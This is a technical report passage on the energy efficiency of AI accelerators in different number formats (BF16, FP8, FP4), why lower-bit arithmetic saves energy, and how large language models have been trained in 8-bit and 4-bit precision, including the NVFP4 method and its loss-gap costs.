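NVIDIA could also have widened the BF16 circuits. Chu and his coauthors interpret its choice not to as a bet that most training and inference will move from BF16 to shorter formats, which seems right. A 16-bit multiplier takes several times the silicon and energy of an 8-bit one, and customers who have already moved to FP8 would not use it. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, by Aubrey, the company's director of technical marketing, describes Rubin's tensor cores as "optimized for low-precision NVFP4 and FP8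 execution".

NVIDIA had made a similar trade a year earlier. The GB300's chip has the same 208 billion transistors as the GB200's, on the same process, so any new circuit had to replace something else. Its FP4 speed rose by half, while its speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI, fell from 2,880 trillion operations per second per rack to 100 trillion. Rubin restored most of the lost 64-bit speed, but Aubrey describes another way to serve customers who need 64-bit numbers. Blackwell and Rubin can do a 64-bit matrix multiplication in several passes over units built for shorter formats, so designing the chip around those formats sacrifices less 64-bit capability.

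Reflection trained Beam in BF16 on GB300 chips. Repeating the run in BF16 on Rubin would raise peak operations per joule by a quarter at most. Moving to Rubin and switching to FP8 would raise them by a factor of 4.3 to 5.4. Utilization would probably fall, for the reasons that apply to any faster chip, but a developer short of power still has a strong reason to make FP8 work.

### A yearly rate for each format

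Two widely used estimates of the long-run trend both concern 16-bit arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* fits a line to 57 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025 and were among the world's ten fastest at the time. It divides each system's peak 16-bit speed by the power of the whole site, including cooling. Where the owner hasn't reported the power, the paper estimates it from the number and type of chips. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Most of the growth came in steps, as NVIDIA's V100 was replaced by the A100 and then the H100. Better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5 percent a year.

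Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the energy efficiency of accelerators alone, excluding the building around them, doubles every two years. It is reassuring that the two estimates agree despite using different methods, although the same few NVIDIA chips strongly influence the first and must also affect the second. By comparison, the energy efficiency of the best conventional supercomputers improved by a factor of about 1.31 a year between 2013 and 2023.

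Neither rate matches what has happened since the H100. At 34 percent a year, 16-bit operations per joule would have grown 3.2-fold over the four years to Rubin, to about 4.5 trillion. Rubin reaches at most 2.2 trillion. Epoch AI's figure for Meta's MTIA, an accelerator already available in 2024, is 2.1 trillion.

Operations per joule grew much faster in the other formats. In FP8, they rose from 2.8 trillion on the H100 to between 7.6 and 9.7 trillion on Rubin, or 28 to 36 percent a year, which matches the old trend. A developer who used FP8 on the H100 and can use FP4 on Rubin gains 52 to 62 percent a year, compared with 5 to 12 percent for one who stays with BF16.

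Over the same four years and between the same two chips, growth rates range from 5 to 62 percent, depending almost entirely on the number format. An average of these rates would not match any actual training run. When halving the bits reliably doubled the speed, one growth rate was enough because it applied to every format, and switching to a format with half the bits added a known factor of two. With Rubin, the gain from switching formats also depends on the chip.

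The measured gain also depends on which generations are compared. From the GB200 to the GB300, operations per joule fell by 14 percent in BF16 and FP8 but rose by 29 percent in FP4, because NVIDIA raised the power and used the increase for FP4 and memory. A year later, NVIDIA more than doubled FP8 operations per joule, so the earlier decline did not mark a trend in 8-bit training.

### Why serving models improves so much faster

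NVIDIA's marketing includes much larger numbers, but they all concern inference, not training. The company advertised the GB200 as 25 times as energy-efficient as the H100, and it claims up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin as for the GB200. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a company measurement of up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt.

On the same pages, NVIDIA claims much smaller gains for training. It projected that GB200s would train a large mixture-of-experts model four times as fast as the same number of H100s. Each GB200 accelerator draws 1.7 times as much power as an H100, so it would do about 2.3 times as much training per joule of accelerator energy, compared with the 25 times advertised for inference. For Rubin, NVIDIA projects that a quarter as many accelerators could train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month. After allowing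 for Rubin's higher power, that is 2.1 to 2.7 times as much training per joule, close to the table's 1.8 to 2.3 for FP8 and FP4.

When a chip serves a model, it generates text one token at a time, and for each token it has to read every parameter it needs from memory. With a single user and 8-bit parameters, it does one multiplication and one addition for each byte it reads. A GB200 accelerator reads 8 trillion bytes a second, so it does 16 trillion operations a second, or 0.3 percent of its FP8 peak. Serving 100 users together allows 100 times as many operations per byte and raises this to about a third of the peak, ignoring the stored conversation that the chip must also reread for each user. In training, the chip uses each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens. Faster memory and links can therefore greatly improve the economics of serving a model while adding much less to training.

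Better memory can't explain a tenfold gain, because Rubin's bandwidth is 2.75 times Blackwell's for 1.5 to 1.9 times the power, a gain of less than two per joule. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, examine the claimed tenfold gain using results that the cloud company CoreWeave published from an early Rubin rack running DeepSeek R1. The gain reaches tenfold when each user receives about 150 tokens a second and the baseline is a GB200 running software from 2025. At lower speeds, the gain over that baseline is less than threefold.

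Rubin served about twice as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack running July 2026 software, at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user. The ratio rose to about 4 at 200 tokens a second and 5.4 at 300. The GB300 could barely run the model at 300 and couldn't reach 350. Ratios near that limit are a poor measure of energy efficiency because the GB300's output approaches zero. Rubin is the better machine for customers who want very fast answers, but its measured advantage depends heavily on the speed chosen for the comparison.

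NVIDIA calculated its "50x" figure for the GB300 over the H100 by multiplying a tenfold increase in speed per user by a fivefold increase in tokens per megawatt. Only the fivefold increase concerns energy, and part of it comes from running the GB300 in FP4 and the H100 in FP8.

These gains do apply to one part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on problems by writing out many attempts, and a program scores them and adjusts the parameters to favor the better ones. Writing the attempts is the same work as serving users, but no one is waiting for an answer, so a developer can use large batches, where Rubin's advantage is closer to twofold than tenfold. Suppose writing attempts took half of a run's energy, and new chips improved that half fivefold, which is a generous assumption, and the rest twofold. The run would then need 35 percent of its former energy, a 2.9-fold gain.

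## Why arithmetic with fewer bits takes less energy

On NVIDIA's Rubin, peak operations per joule are more than four times as high in FP8 as in BF16, although FP8 numbers have half as many bits. Part of the gain arises because a circuit for shorter numbers has fewer transistors to switch. The rest comes from how much of the chip NVIDIA devoted to short formats.

### What the bits stand for

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with powers of two instead of ten. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits select a power of two, and the mantissa bits select one of the evenly spaced steps between that power and the next. In a format with M mantissa bits,

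**value = ± 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + mantissa ÷ 2^M)**

The bias is a constant, fixed for each format, that allows negative exponents. When the exponent bits are all zero, the chip replaces the 1 in the brackets with 0 and treats the exponent as 1, which lets the format represent zero. Engineers name formats by how they split the bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

| Format | Smallest positive value | Largest value | Worst rounding error | π becomes |
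|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (E8M7) | 9×10^-41 | 3.4×10^38 | 0.4% | 3.140625 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 0.000015 | 57,344 | 11% | 3 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 0.002 | 448 | 5.9% | 3.25 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 0.5 | 6 | 20% | 3 |

The errors are relative to the number itself and get worse close to the smallest value.

A format's exponent bits determine its range, and its mantissa bits determine its precision. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, so it covers the same range with far fewer distinct values. Getting enough range and precision is harder with only eight bits, so FP8 comes in two versions. Its designers intended E4M3 for a model's parameters and the values that pass between its layers, and E5M2 for gradients, the corrections calculated for each parameter, which vary more in size.

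E2M1 has few enough values to list them all. Its exponent bias is 1, so exponent bits 11 with mantissa bit 1 represent 2^(3−1) × 1.5 = 6.

| Exponent bits | Mantissa 0 | Mantissa 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 |

The sign bit adds the negatives of these and a second zero, which makes 15 different values.

### One scale for a block of numbers

The largest E2M1 value is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one, and the numbers in a model vary much more than that. The chip therefore stores a shared scale for each small block of numbers. It divides each number in the block by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest E2M1 value, and multiplies by the scale later.

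NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the two main 4-bit formats. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, so each number takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale stored in E4M3 format, so each number takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits. NVFP4 also needs one 32-bit scale for the whole table of numbers because E4M3 has a limited range, but the storage this adds is negligible across thousands of numbers.

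This example applies the procedure to a row of eight numbers (a real block would have 16 or 32). The largest magnitude is 0.75, and dividing it by 6 gives a scale of 0.125, which both formats can store exactly. The last column shows the results for the first seven numbers if the eighth is −6 instead of −0.75.

| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest E2M1 value | Restored | Error | Restored beside −6 |
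|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0175 | 0 |
| −0.13 | −1.04 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 1.68 | 1.5 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 2.40 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| −0.35 | −2.80 | −3 | −0.375 | 0.025 | −0.5 |
| 0.46 | 3.68 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.56 | 4.48 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| −0.75 | −6 | −6 | −0.75 | 0 | – |

The outlier raises the scale to 1. Three of its seven neighbors then round to zero and the other four round to 0.5 or -0.5, so the neighbors' average error rises from 0.03 to 0.12. In BF16, the outlier would not affect its neighbors, because every number has its own exponent.

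NVFP4's smaller blocks limit this damage to 15 neighbors instead of 31, and its finer scales also help. If the largest number in a block is 0.85, the ideal scale is about 0.142. NVFP4 can store 0.1406, which reproduces 0.85 as 0.84. The nearest scales MXFP4 can store are 0.125 and 0.25. Dividing 0.85 by 0.125 gives 6.8, which the chip clips to 6, while dividing by 0.25 gives 3.4, which it rounds to 3. Both scales reproduce 0.85 as 0.75. The larger scale also leaves ±4 and ±6 unused, so only 11 values are available for the whole block.

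### Multiplication shrinks fastest

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit compares the signs, adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. It multiplies the mantissas by long multiplication, multiplying every bit of one by every bit of the other and adding up the results. Each mantissa also has a leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so a BF16 multiplication takes 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products, an E4M3 multiplication 16, an E5M2 multiplication 9 and an E2M1 multiplication 4. The circuit's area and energy also grow roughly with the square of the number of mantissa bits.

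The best-known figures are from 2014, when Mark Horowitz of Stanford published the energy per operation for 45-nanometer chips. A 32-bit integer multiplication took 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one took 0.2, so four times the bits took almost 16 times the energy. Additions took 0.1 and 0.03 picojoules, a ratio of about 3. The absolute figures are out of date, but the ratios still illustrate that multiplication energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, while addition energy grows roughly in proportion to it.

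Other parts of the multiplier shrink more slowly. In *Jack Unit* (2025), which designs a circuit for mixed formats, the mantissa multiplier accounts for 71 percent of the power of a BF16 multiplier but only 47 percent of an FP8 one. If its power falls to a quarter, as the count of one-bit products suggests, those shares imply that everything else falls by about a third, and the total by a factor of 2.7 instead of 4. *The AetherFloat Family* (2026) compares an 8-bit unit that has a 3×3 mantissa multiplier with an E4M3 unit that has the usual 4×4. The smaller multiplier needs 44 percent fewer one-bit products, but the complete unit uses only 22 percent less power. (Its exponents also work differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

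### Addition hardly shrinks, so designers share it

Chips add each product to a running total, which needs many more bits than the inputs. A training run adds up thousands of products at a time, and a 4-bit total would lose the small ones to rounding. Chips generally keep the total in FP32 even when the inputs are FP4. For each addition, the circuit shifts the new product to line up with the total, adds it and rounds the result, and none of these steps takes much less energy when the inputs are shorter.

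*TransDot* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes an arithmetic unit that handles several formats and reports its energy use from simulations of the finished layout. When the unit did one multiplication and addition at a time, going from FP16 (another 16-bit format) to FP8 cut the energy per operation by 20 percent, from 2.76 to 2.21 picojoules. The unit can also add several products together before updating the 32-bit total, so that two FP16 products, four FP8 products or eight FP4 products share one update. In this mode, an operation takes 1.80 picojoules in FP16, 0.84 in FP8 and 0.41 in FP4.

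Most of the practical saving depends on packing. A program that stores numbers in eight bits but doesn't use the chip's 8-bit arithmetic saves much less. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) found that one of the instructions for FP8 multiplication on the H100 and B200 converts the numbers to FP16 and sends them to the 16-bit circuits. A program that uses this instruction saves only on memory traffic.

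Members of the same group then built an array of 256 such units and simulated it on data from a real language model (Wang, Bishop and Li, 2026, *MFSA*). The simulated array used 1.80 picojoules per operation in BF16, 0.90 in FP8 and 0.45 in FP4. Energy per operation halves at each step because the array does twice as many operations while drawing the same 1.85 watts. Under the square law alone, it would fall further. Four FP8 multiplications need 64 one-bit products, half the 128 that two BF16 multiplications need. But four products also need more exponent circuits and more shifting than two, which in this design roughly offsets the saving from fewer one-bit products.

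Block scaling offsets a little of the energy saving. Since MXFP4's scales are powers of two, the circuit can apply them by adding to an exponent. In the same paper, support for these scales raised energy per operation by 5.4 percent with a careful design and 16.8 percent with a simple one. NVFP4's scales require multiplication. Supporting both kinds added 7.3 percent to the array's power with the best design and 24 percent with the simple one.

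Small additions to a 4-bit arithmetic unit can raise its power and area substantially because the unit contains so little circuitry. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) proposes a more accurate 4-bit format whose arithmetic needs slightly wider numbers and one extra multiplier. These changes raised the unit's power by 28 percent and its area by 67 percent, though the increase would be a much smaller share of a whole chip. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) instead proposes a format that uses plain integer arithmetic for most operations, and estimates that it needs about 10 percent less power than NVFP4.

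### Moving data saves in proportion to the bits

A wire carries one bit at a time, so moving half as many bits takes half the energy. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements for NVIDIA's A100. Reading a byte from the high-bandwidth memory beside the chip takes 105 picojoules, compared with 38 from the large cache on the chip and 13 from the small memories next to the arithmetic units. Reading a two-byte BF16 number from the high-bandwidth memory therefore takes 210 picojoules, as much as 300 of the chip's 16-bit matrix operations at 0.70 picojoules each. Reading the same number in NVFP4 would take 59 picojoules.

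In the A100 measurements, an operation on zeros still takes 0.37 picojoules, even though it switches few of the multiplier's transistors. About half of the 0.70 picojoules per operation therefore seems to go to clock signals, control and other work that the chip does whatever the values are. Operations outside the matrix units take about 13 picojoules each. NVIDIA's FP4 training method keeps many of these in 16 or 32 bits, including the steps that rescale values between layers, so FP4 does not reduce their energy use.

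In a large matrix multiplication, the chip uses each number it fetches many times, so moving data takes a modest share of the energy. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that a B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, used to multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in block-scaled FP8. With NVIDIA's best program for the job, the multiplication took 0.403 joules, or 0.37 picojoules for each of the 1.1 trillion operations. These figures cover the whole board, including memory and idle power. In their model of a similar program, moving data takes 18 percent of the energy.

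The table puts these results together, in picojoules per operation.

| Circuit | Source | FP32 | BF16 or FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One TransDot unit, simulated | Wang and colleagues | 3.75 | 1.80 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| MFSA array, simulated | Wang and colleagues | 3.68 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A100, matrix units only | Karfakis and colleagues | – | 0.70 | – | – |
| H100, matrix units only | *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) | – | 0.52 | – | – |
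| B200, whole board | Liu and colleagues | – | – | 0.37 | – |

Only comparisons within a row isolate the effect of the format, because the circuits come from different manufacturing generations and the B200 figure includes much more than arithmetic. In both simulated designs, each halving of the bits appears to save about half the energy.

When a chip is busy, using fewer bits saves energy by shortening the run rather than by lowering the power draw. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) recorded power while AMD's MI300A ran a scientific benchmark in full precision and again with some of the work in a shorter format. The chips drew about the same power in both runs, but the main computation finished much sooner in the second.

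### What designers choose to build

An FP8 mantissa multiplier forms 16 one-bit products and a BF16 multiplier forms 64, so four FP8 multipliers fit in the space of one BF16 multiplier. Designers often include only two, because the wires into a unit carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, and a unit that takes in one pair of 16-bit numbers can take in only two pairs of 8-bit numbers. *Dual-Precision Floating Point Multiply-Accumulate Processing Engine for AI Applications* (Kumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4×4 multiplier that does one FP8 multiplication or likewise splits into only two 2×2 multipliers for FP4, although four would fit by area.

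To use the remaining room, a designer has to widen the inputs and the adders as well, and the added circuits sit idle whenever the chip works in BF16. Chip makers disagree about whether this is worthwhile. According to a comparison by Wang and colleagues, moving from BF16 to an 8-bit format doubles the peak speed of NVIDIA's B200 and Google's Ironwood, quadruples that of Amazon's Trainium3, and leaves that of Tesla's Dojo unchanged. Trainium3 runs 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. Such different ratios could reflect designers' guesses about what customers will run, but can't be explained by the energy of a one-bit product.

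Extra circuits can more than double throughput when the bits halve, as in FP4 on the GB300 and FP8 on Rubin. They raise the peak speed but don't reduce the energy each operation uses, and that energy determines how fast a chip can run at its power limit. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the B200 had slowed its clock to stay within its limit of 1,000 watts. When they rewrote the program to move less data, it used 5.6 percent less energy and ran 5.2 percent faster, even though it needed slightly more clock cycles. The original program used 0.37 picojoules per operation, so it did about a third fewer operations per joule than the specifications of the closely related GB200 imply (1,200 watts divided by 5×10^15 operations per second is 0.24 picojoules).

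The gap between peak and sustained throughput could be wider for FP4. The GB300's FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak, so to sustain both at the same power, it would have to use a third as much energy per operation in FP4. If its FP8 operations used 0.37 picojoules each, as on the B200, with 18 percent going to data movement, the data movement energy would fall by a little under half, because block-scaled FP8 takes 8.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5. The rest of the energy would then have to fall by a factor of 3.5. The mantissa multiplier's energy can fall that much, but the energy for accumulation and control probably can't, and total energy fell by a factor of two in the two simulated designs. Dividing the FP4 peak by the rated power may therefore overestimate what the chip can sustain, but only a measurement could show by how much.

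### Why operations in different formats are not the same quantity

An FP4 operation takes less energy than a BF16 operation because it involves less computation, though both count as one floating-point operation. Ignoring signs and zero, multiplying two FP4 numbers in the E2M1 format has only 18 possible results, from 0.25 to 36. In a BF16 multiplication, each input can have any of 128 mantissas and a wide range of exponents.

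Software can replace one FP32 multiplication with several BF16 ones, which allows a rough comparison of their energy use. An FP32 mantissa has 24 bits, including its leading 1, so it can be split into three 8-bit pieces that each fit in a BF16 number. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of the other takes nine BF16 multiplications. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested this method on a GB200. For large matrices, it took less than half the time of the chip's own FP32 arithmetic and was about 40 percent more energy-efficient, even though it used nine times as many operations to reach the same mathematical result.

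Multiplying two BF16 numbers by splitting their mantissas into 2-bit pieces in the same way would take 4 × 4 = 16 FP4 multiplications. The GB300 does only six FP4 operations in the time of one BF16 operation, so this method would be slower than using its BF16 circuits. Its FP4 speed is useful only for work that can tolerate the rounding.

Much of training can use fewer bits, at least with the right precautions. The usual formula for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, gives the same total whichever format a developer uses, and a single run often mixes formats. When NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, it left 16 percent of the linear layers (where most of the matrix multiplication happens) in BF16. The FLOP total for that run counts 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally, though one 16-bit multiplication by the schoolbook method takes sixteen 4-bit multiplications.

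## Whether large models can be trained with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Developers have trained large models mostly in 8-bit numbers since 2024, and in June 2026 NVIDIA described a 550-billion-parameter model that it had trained mostly in 4-bit numbers. Both kinds of run keep some of the work in 16 or 32 bits because a few parts of training fail at lower precision. Those parts are small, but they take a larger share of the time as the rest gets faster.

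### The three multiplications in a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of parameters, called weights. Training it takes three matrix multiplications. In the table, X is the layer's inputs, W is its weights, and G is the gradient that comes back from the next layer, which measures how much the model's error changes for a small change in each of this layer's outputs. The superscript T means that the chip swaps the matrix's rows and columns.

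| Multiplication | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | X × W | Outputs for the next layer |
| Input gradient | G × Wᵀ | Gradient for the previous layer |
| Weight gradient | Xᵀ × G | A correction for each weight |

For each weight matrix, training requires three matrix multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each takes two operations per weight per token, which gives the usual total of six. A chip can do all three in 8 or 4 bits after rounding both input matrices to that format.

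NVIDIA's 4-bit method, described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, keeps many parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. These include the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, the final layer, which turns numbers back into predictions, and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens according to their relevance to the current one. Attention has since started to move to shorter formats. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) uses NVFP4 for the multiplication that scores how relevant tokens are to each other. It keeps BF16 for the multiplication that combines information using those scores, because rounding there did much more damage.

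The chip also keeps a master copy of every weight in 32 bits. A training step might change a weight by 0.0003, but BF16 values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so a BF16 weight of 1 would round back to 1 after every such step. The 32-bit copy accumulates these small changes, and the chip makes a fresh 4-bit copy from it for the multiplications.

### Training in 8 bits

The turning point for 8-bit training was DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8. In trials on smaller models, its technical report put the loss within 0.25 percent of BF16's. (Loss is the error that training tries to reduce. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.)

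DeepSeek's main precaution was to use many scales. NVIDIA did the same in the 8-bit model it used as a baseline for testing NVFP4, with one scale for each 128-by-128 tile of weights and one for each run of 128 inputs or gradients. It used E4M3 for every linear layer except those in the first block and the last two blocks, which it kept in BF16.

Shorter numbers also reduce memory use and the amount of data sent between chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that FP8 frees about 16 gigabytes per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 and speeds up the exchange of parameters. By 2025, NVIDIA was describing FP8 training as widely adopted.

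### Four repairs for 4-bit training

When NVIDIA simply rounded everything in the linear layers to NVFP4, training diverged early, with the loss rising instead of falling. Its method adds four changes, each to fix a different problem.

The first fault is that ordinary rounding is biased. Before scaling, the smallest positive FP4 value is 0.5, so every 0.1 rounds to zero. If a weight's gradient is 0.1 at each of a thousand steps, all thousand are lost. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighboring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. It turns 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into zero the other four times, so the average is still 0.1. This adds noise, doubling the typical error for 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.2. Noise in the gradients does little harm because training averages over many of them. NVIDIA trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model stably with stochastic rounding on the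 gradients, but the loss diverged when it used stochastic rounding on the weights or the layers' inputs.

Outliers cause the second fault, since one large number forces a coarse scale on its whole block. A Hadamard transform replaces 16 numbers with 16 sums and differences of them, each divided by 4. An outlier of 8 then adds 2 or −2 to every result, so the largest number in the block is usually smaller and the scale can be finer. The transform can also create an outlier from a regular pattern. Sixteen equal numbers would become one number four times as large and fifteen zeros, so NVIDIA first flips signs in a random pattern. Applying the same transform to both tables in a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged, so only the rounding differs. NVIDIA uses the transform only for the weight gradient, because it made results worse in the other two multiplications in the 1.2-billion-parameter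 model.

A third problem is that the same weight can round to two different values in the forward and input-gradient multiplications. Numbers that share a scale have to lie along the direction in which the chip adds up products, and for the weights that direction switches between rows and columns from one multiplication to the other. The gradient can therefore be computed with slightly different weights from those used in the forward multiplication. NVIDIA fixes this by giving each 16-by-16 tile of weights a single scale for both directions.

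The last fix is to keep some layers in BF16. The final layers have the largest rounding errors in their weight gradients, and they seem to need more range and precision than FP4 offers. The 1.2-billion-parameter model trained normally with its last four blocks in BF16, but keeping the first four in BF16 instead did not stabilize it.

### What the long runs found

NVIDIA reported in September 2025 that it had used the full method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and had trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1 percent of the 8-bit model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly above 1.5 percent near the end, when NVIDIA reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights). The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, with 62.58 percent for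 the 4-bit model and 62.62 percent for the 8-bit model. The 4-bit model did worse on two coding tests, averaging 56.7 against 59.5, but NVIDIA suspects that difference is noise.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit methods with BF16 on runs of up to a trillion tokens. Instead of stochastic rounding, its best recipe removes bias by rotating each block at random and correcting its scale, which adds less noise. The recipe also uses finer scales for weights instead of sharing one across each 16-by-16 block, and chooses between two scales for many blocks. The final gap to BF16 was under 1.2 percent for a dense model of 8 billion parameters and under 0.81 percent for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With NVIDIA's 2025 method, the gaps were larger by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively. Training loss differed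 by at most 0.06 percent across three repeats of NVIDIA's method, so the improvement is real. However, most test scores changed by no more than they did between repeats.

Both results depend on keeping the last 15 percent of layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit numbers in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the run looked healthy for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Weaker recipes often looked better than stronger ones at first, and the ranking did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens. A short experiment can therefore reveal that a method is very bad, but cannot establish that a promising one will keep working in a longer run. This is a reason for caution about *Full-Stack FP4*, which quantizes every block but compares its design choices on 20 billion tokens.

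However, some designs may not need the exempt layers. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that was trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting its first or last layers. Like other models in its family, Dory keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length, which may prevent the extreme values that cause problems in other models.

### Released models of 2026

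Four models released in 2026 come with a published account of their training format.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Training tokens | Main format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | NVFP4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 |
| Dory1.0-4B | 4 billion | 4.5 trillion, then more in BF16 | NVFP4 |
| Beam | 501 billion (23.4 billion) | 23.8 trillion | BF16 |

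NVIDIA made both Nemotron models and has an interest in showing that customers can use the fast 4-bit circuits it sells. But it released the models, so anyone can test them. Before any fine-tuning, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 79 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 63 percent for DeepSeek's V3.2 and 69 percent for Kimi K2, two other large open models. Better data could explain the lead, but a training method that seriously damaged learning would probably not have produced it.

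Training a second copy of Ultra in BF16 would have taken a great deal of compute, so NVIDIA used a check that needed less. At 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, it copied the model, switched the copy to BF16, and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average gap of less than 0.4 percent between the 4-bit run and these copies. The true gap could be larger, since 74 billion tokens in BF16 may not undo all the effects of training on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, although NVIDIA's earlier experiments suggest that switching undoes most of the harm.

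The run diverged twice. The first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, happened because NVIDIA had started summing the final layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to reduce communication, and small contributions were lost in the rounding. Going back to FP32 solved the problem. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. A copy in BF16 diverged in the same way, so 4-bit rounding at that moment did not cause it, though the long 4-bit run before it could have left the model fragile. NVIDIA went back to 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early, and ended training at 20 trillion.

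*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that 7 percent of the model's weight gradients were exactly zero by the end of training. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 over a trillion tokens, mostly by rounding tiny gradients to zero. The BF16 model reached the same number of zeros after about 10 trillion tokens, so 4-bit training appears to speed up a process that also happens in BF16. When NVIDIA tried switching Super to 8 bits at 19 trillion tokens, the loss improved but the test scores did not, so it kept the 4-bit version.

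### What a loss gap costs in compute

A gap of 1 percent sounds trivial, but reducing loss by 1 percent takes a lot of compute. The usual way to estimate how much is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022:

**L = 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 + 1.69**

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last term, 1.69, is a floor that no amount of training can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more data, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154. A run whose loss is too high by a fraction g is then worth this share of its nominal compute:

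**share kept = (1 + g × L ÷ (L − 1.69))^−6.5**

For 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.04, which is 0.35 above the floor. The 4-bit run's 1.2 percent gap from BF16 adds 0.0245 to the loss, or 7 percent of that 0.35. The operations needed scale as the loss above the floor to the power −6.5, and 1.07^−6.5 is about 0.65, so BF16 could have reached the same loss with about 65 percent of the operations.

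| Loss gap | Share kept, run of 5×10^22 operations | Share kept, run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 91% | 77% |
| 0.4% | 86% | 66% |
| 0.8% | 75% | 45% |
| 1.2% | 65% | 31% |

The same percentage increase in loss takes more compute to make up in a larger run, because a well-trained model's loss is already close to the lowest it can reach and further training reduces it only slightly.

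These shares are probably too low, because the formula seems to overestimate how many extra tokens a less accurate format needs. NVIDIA compared MXFP4 with its own format, NVFP4, by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. With MXFP4, the model's loss was about 2.5 percent higher than with BF16; with NVFP4, it was 1.5 percent higher. The formula predicts that MXFP4 would need 54 percent more tokens to match NVFP4, but in the experiment it needed 36 percent more. Hoffmann's constants come from different text and models, so an error of this size is unsurprising.

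The gap also seems to shrink as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model trained with fewer bits behaves like a smaller model trained at full precision. *QuEST* (2025) applies this idea by multiplying the parameter count N in Hoffmann's formula by a factor that depends on the number of bits. A gap of 1.2 percent at 8 billion parameters corresponds to a factor of 0.68, as if the model had only 5.4 billion. In a run of 10^26 operations, the same factor would produce a gap of about 0.4 percent. On this view, 4-bit training loses the equivalent of about a third of the compute at every scale, even though the percentage gap shrinks.

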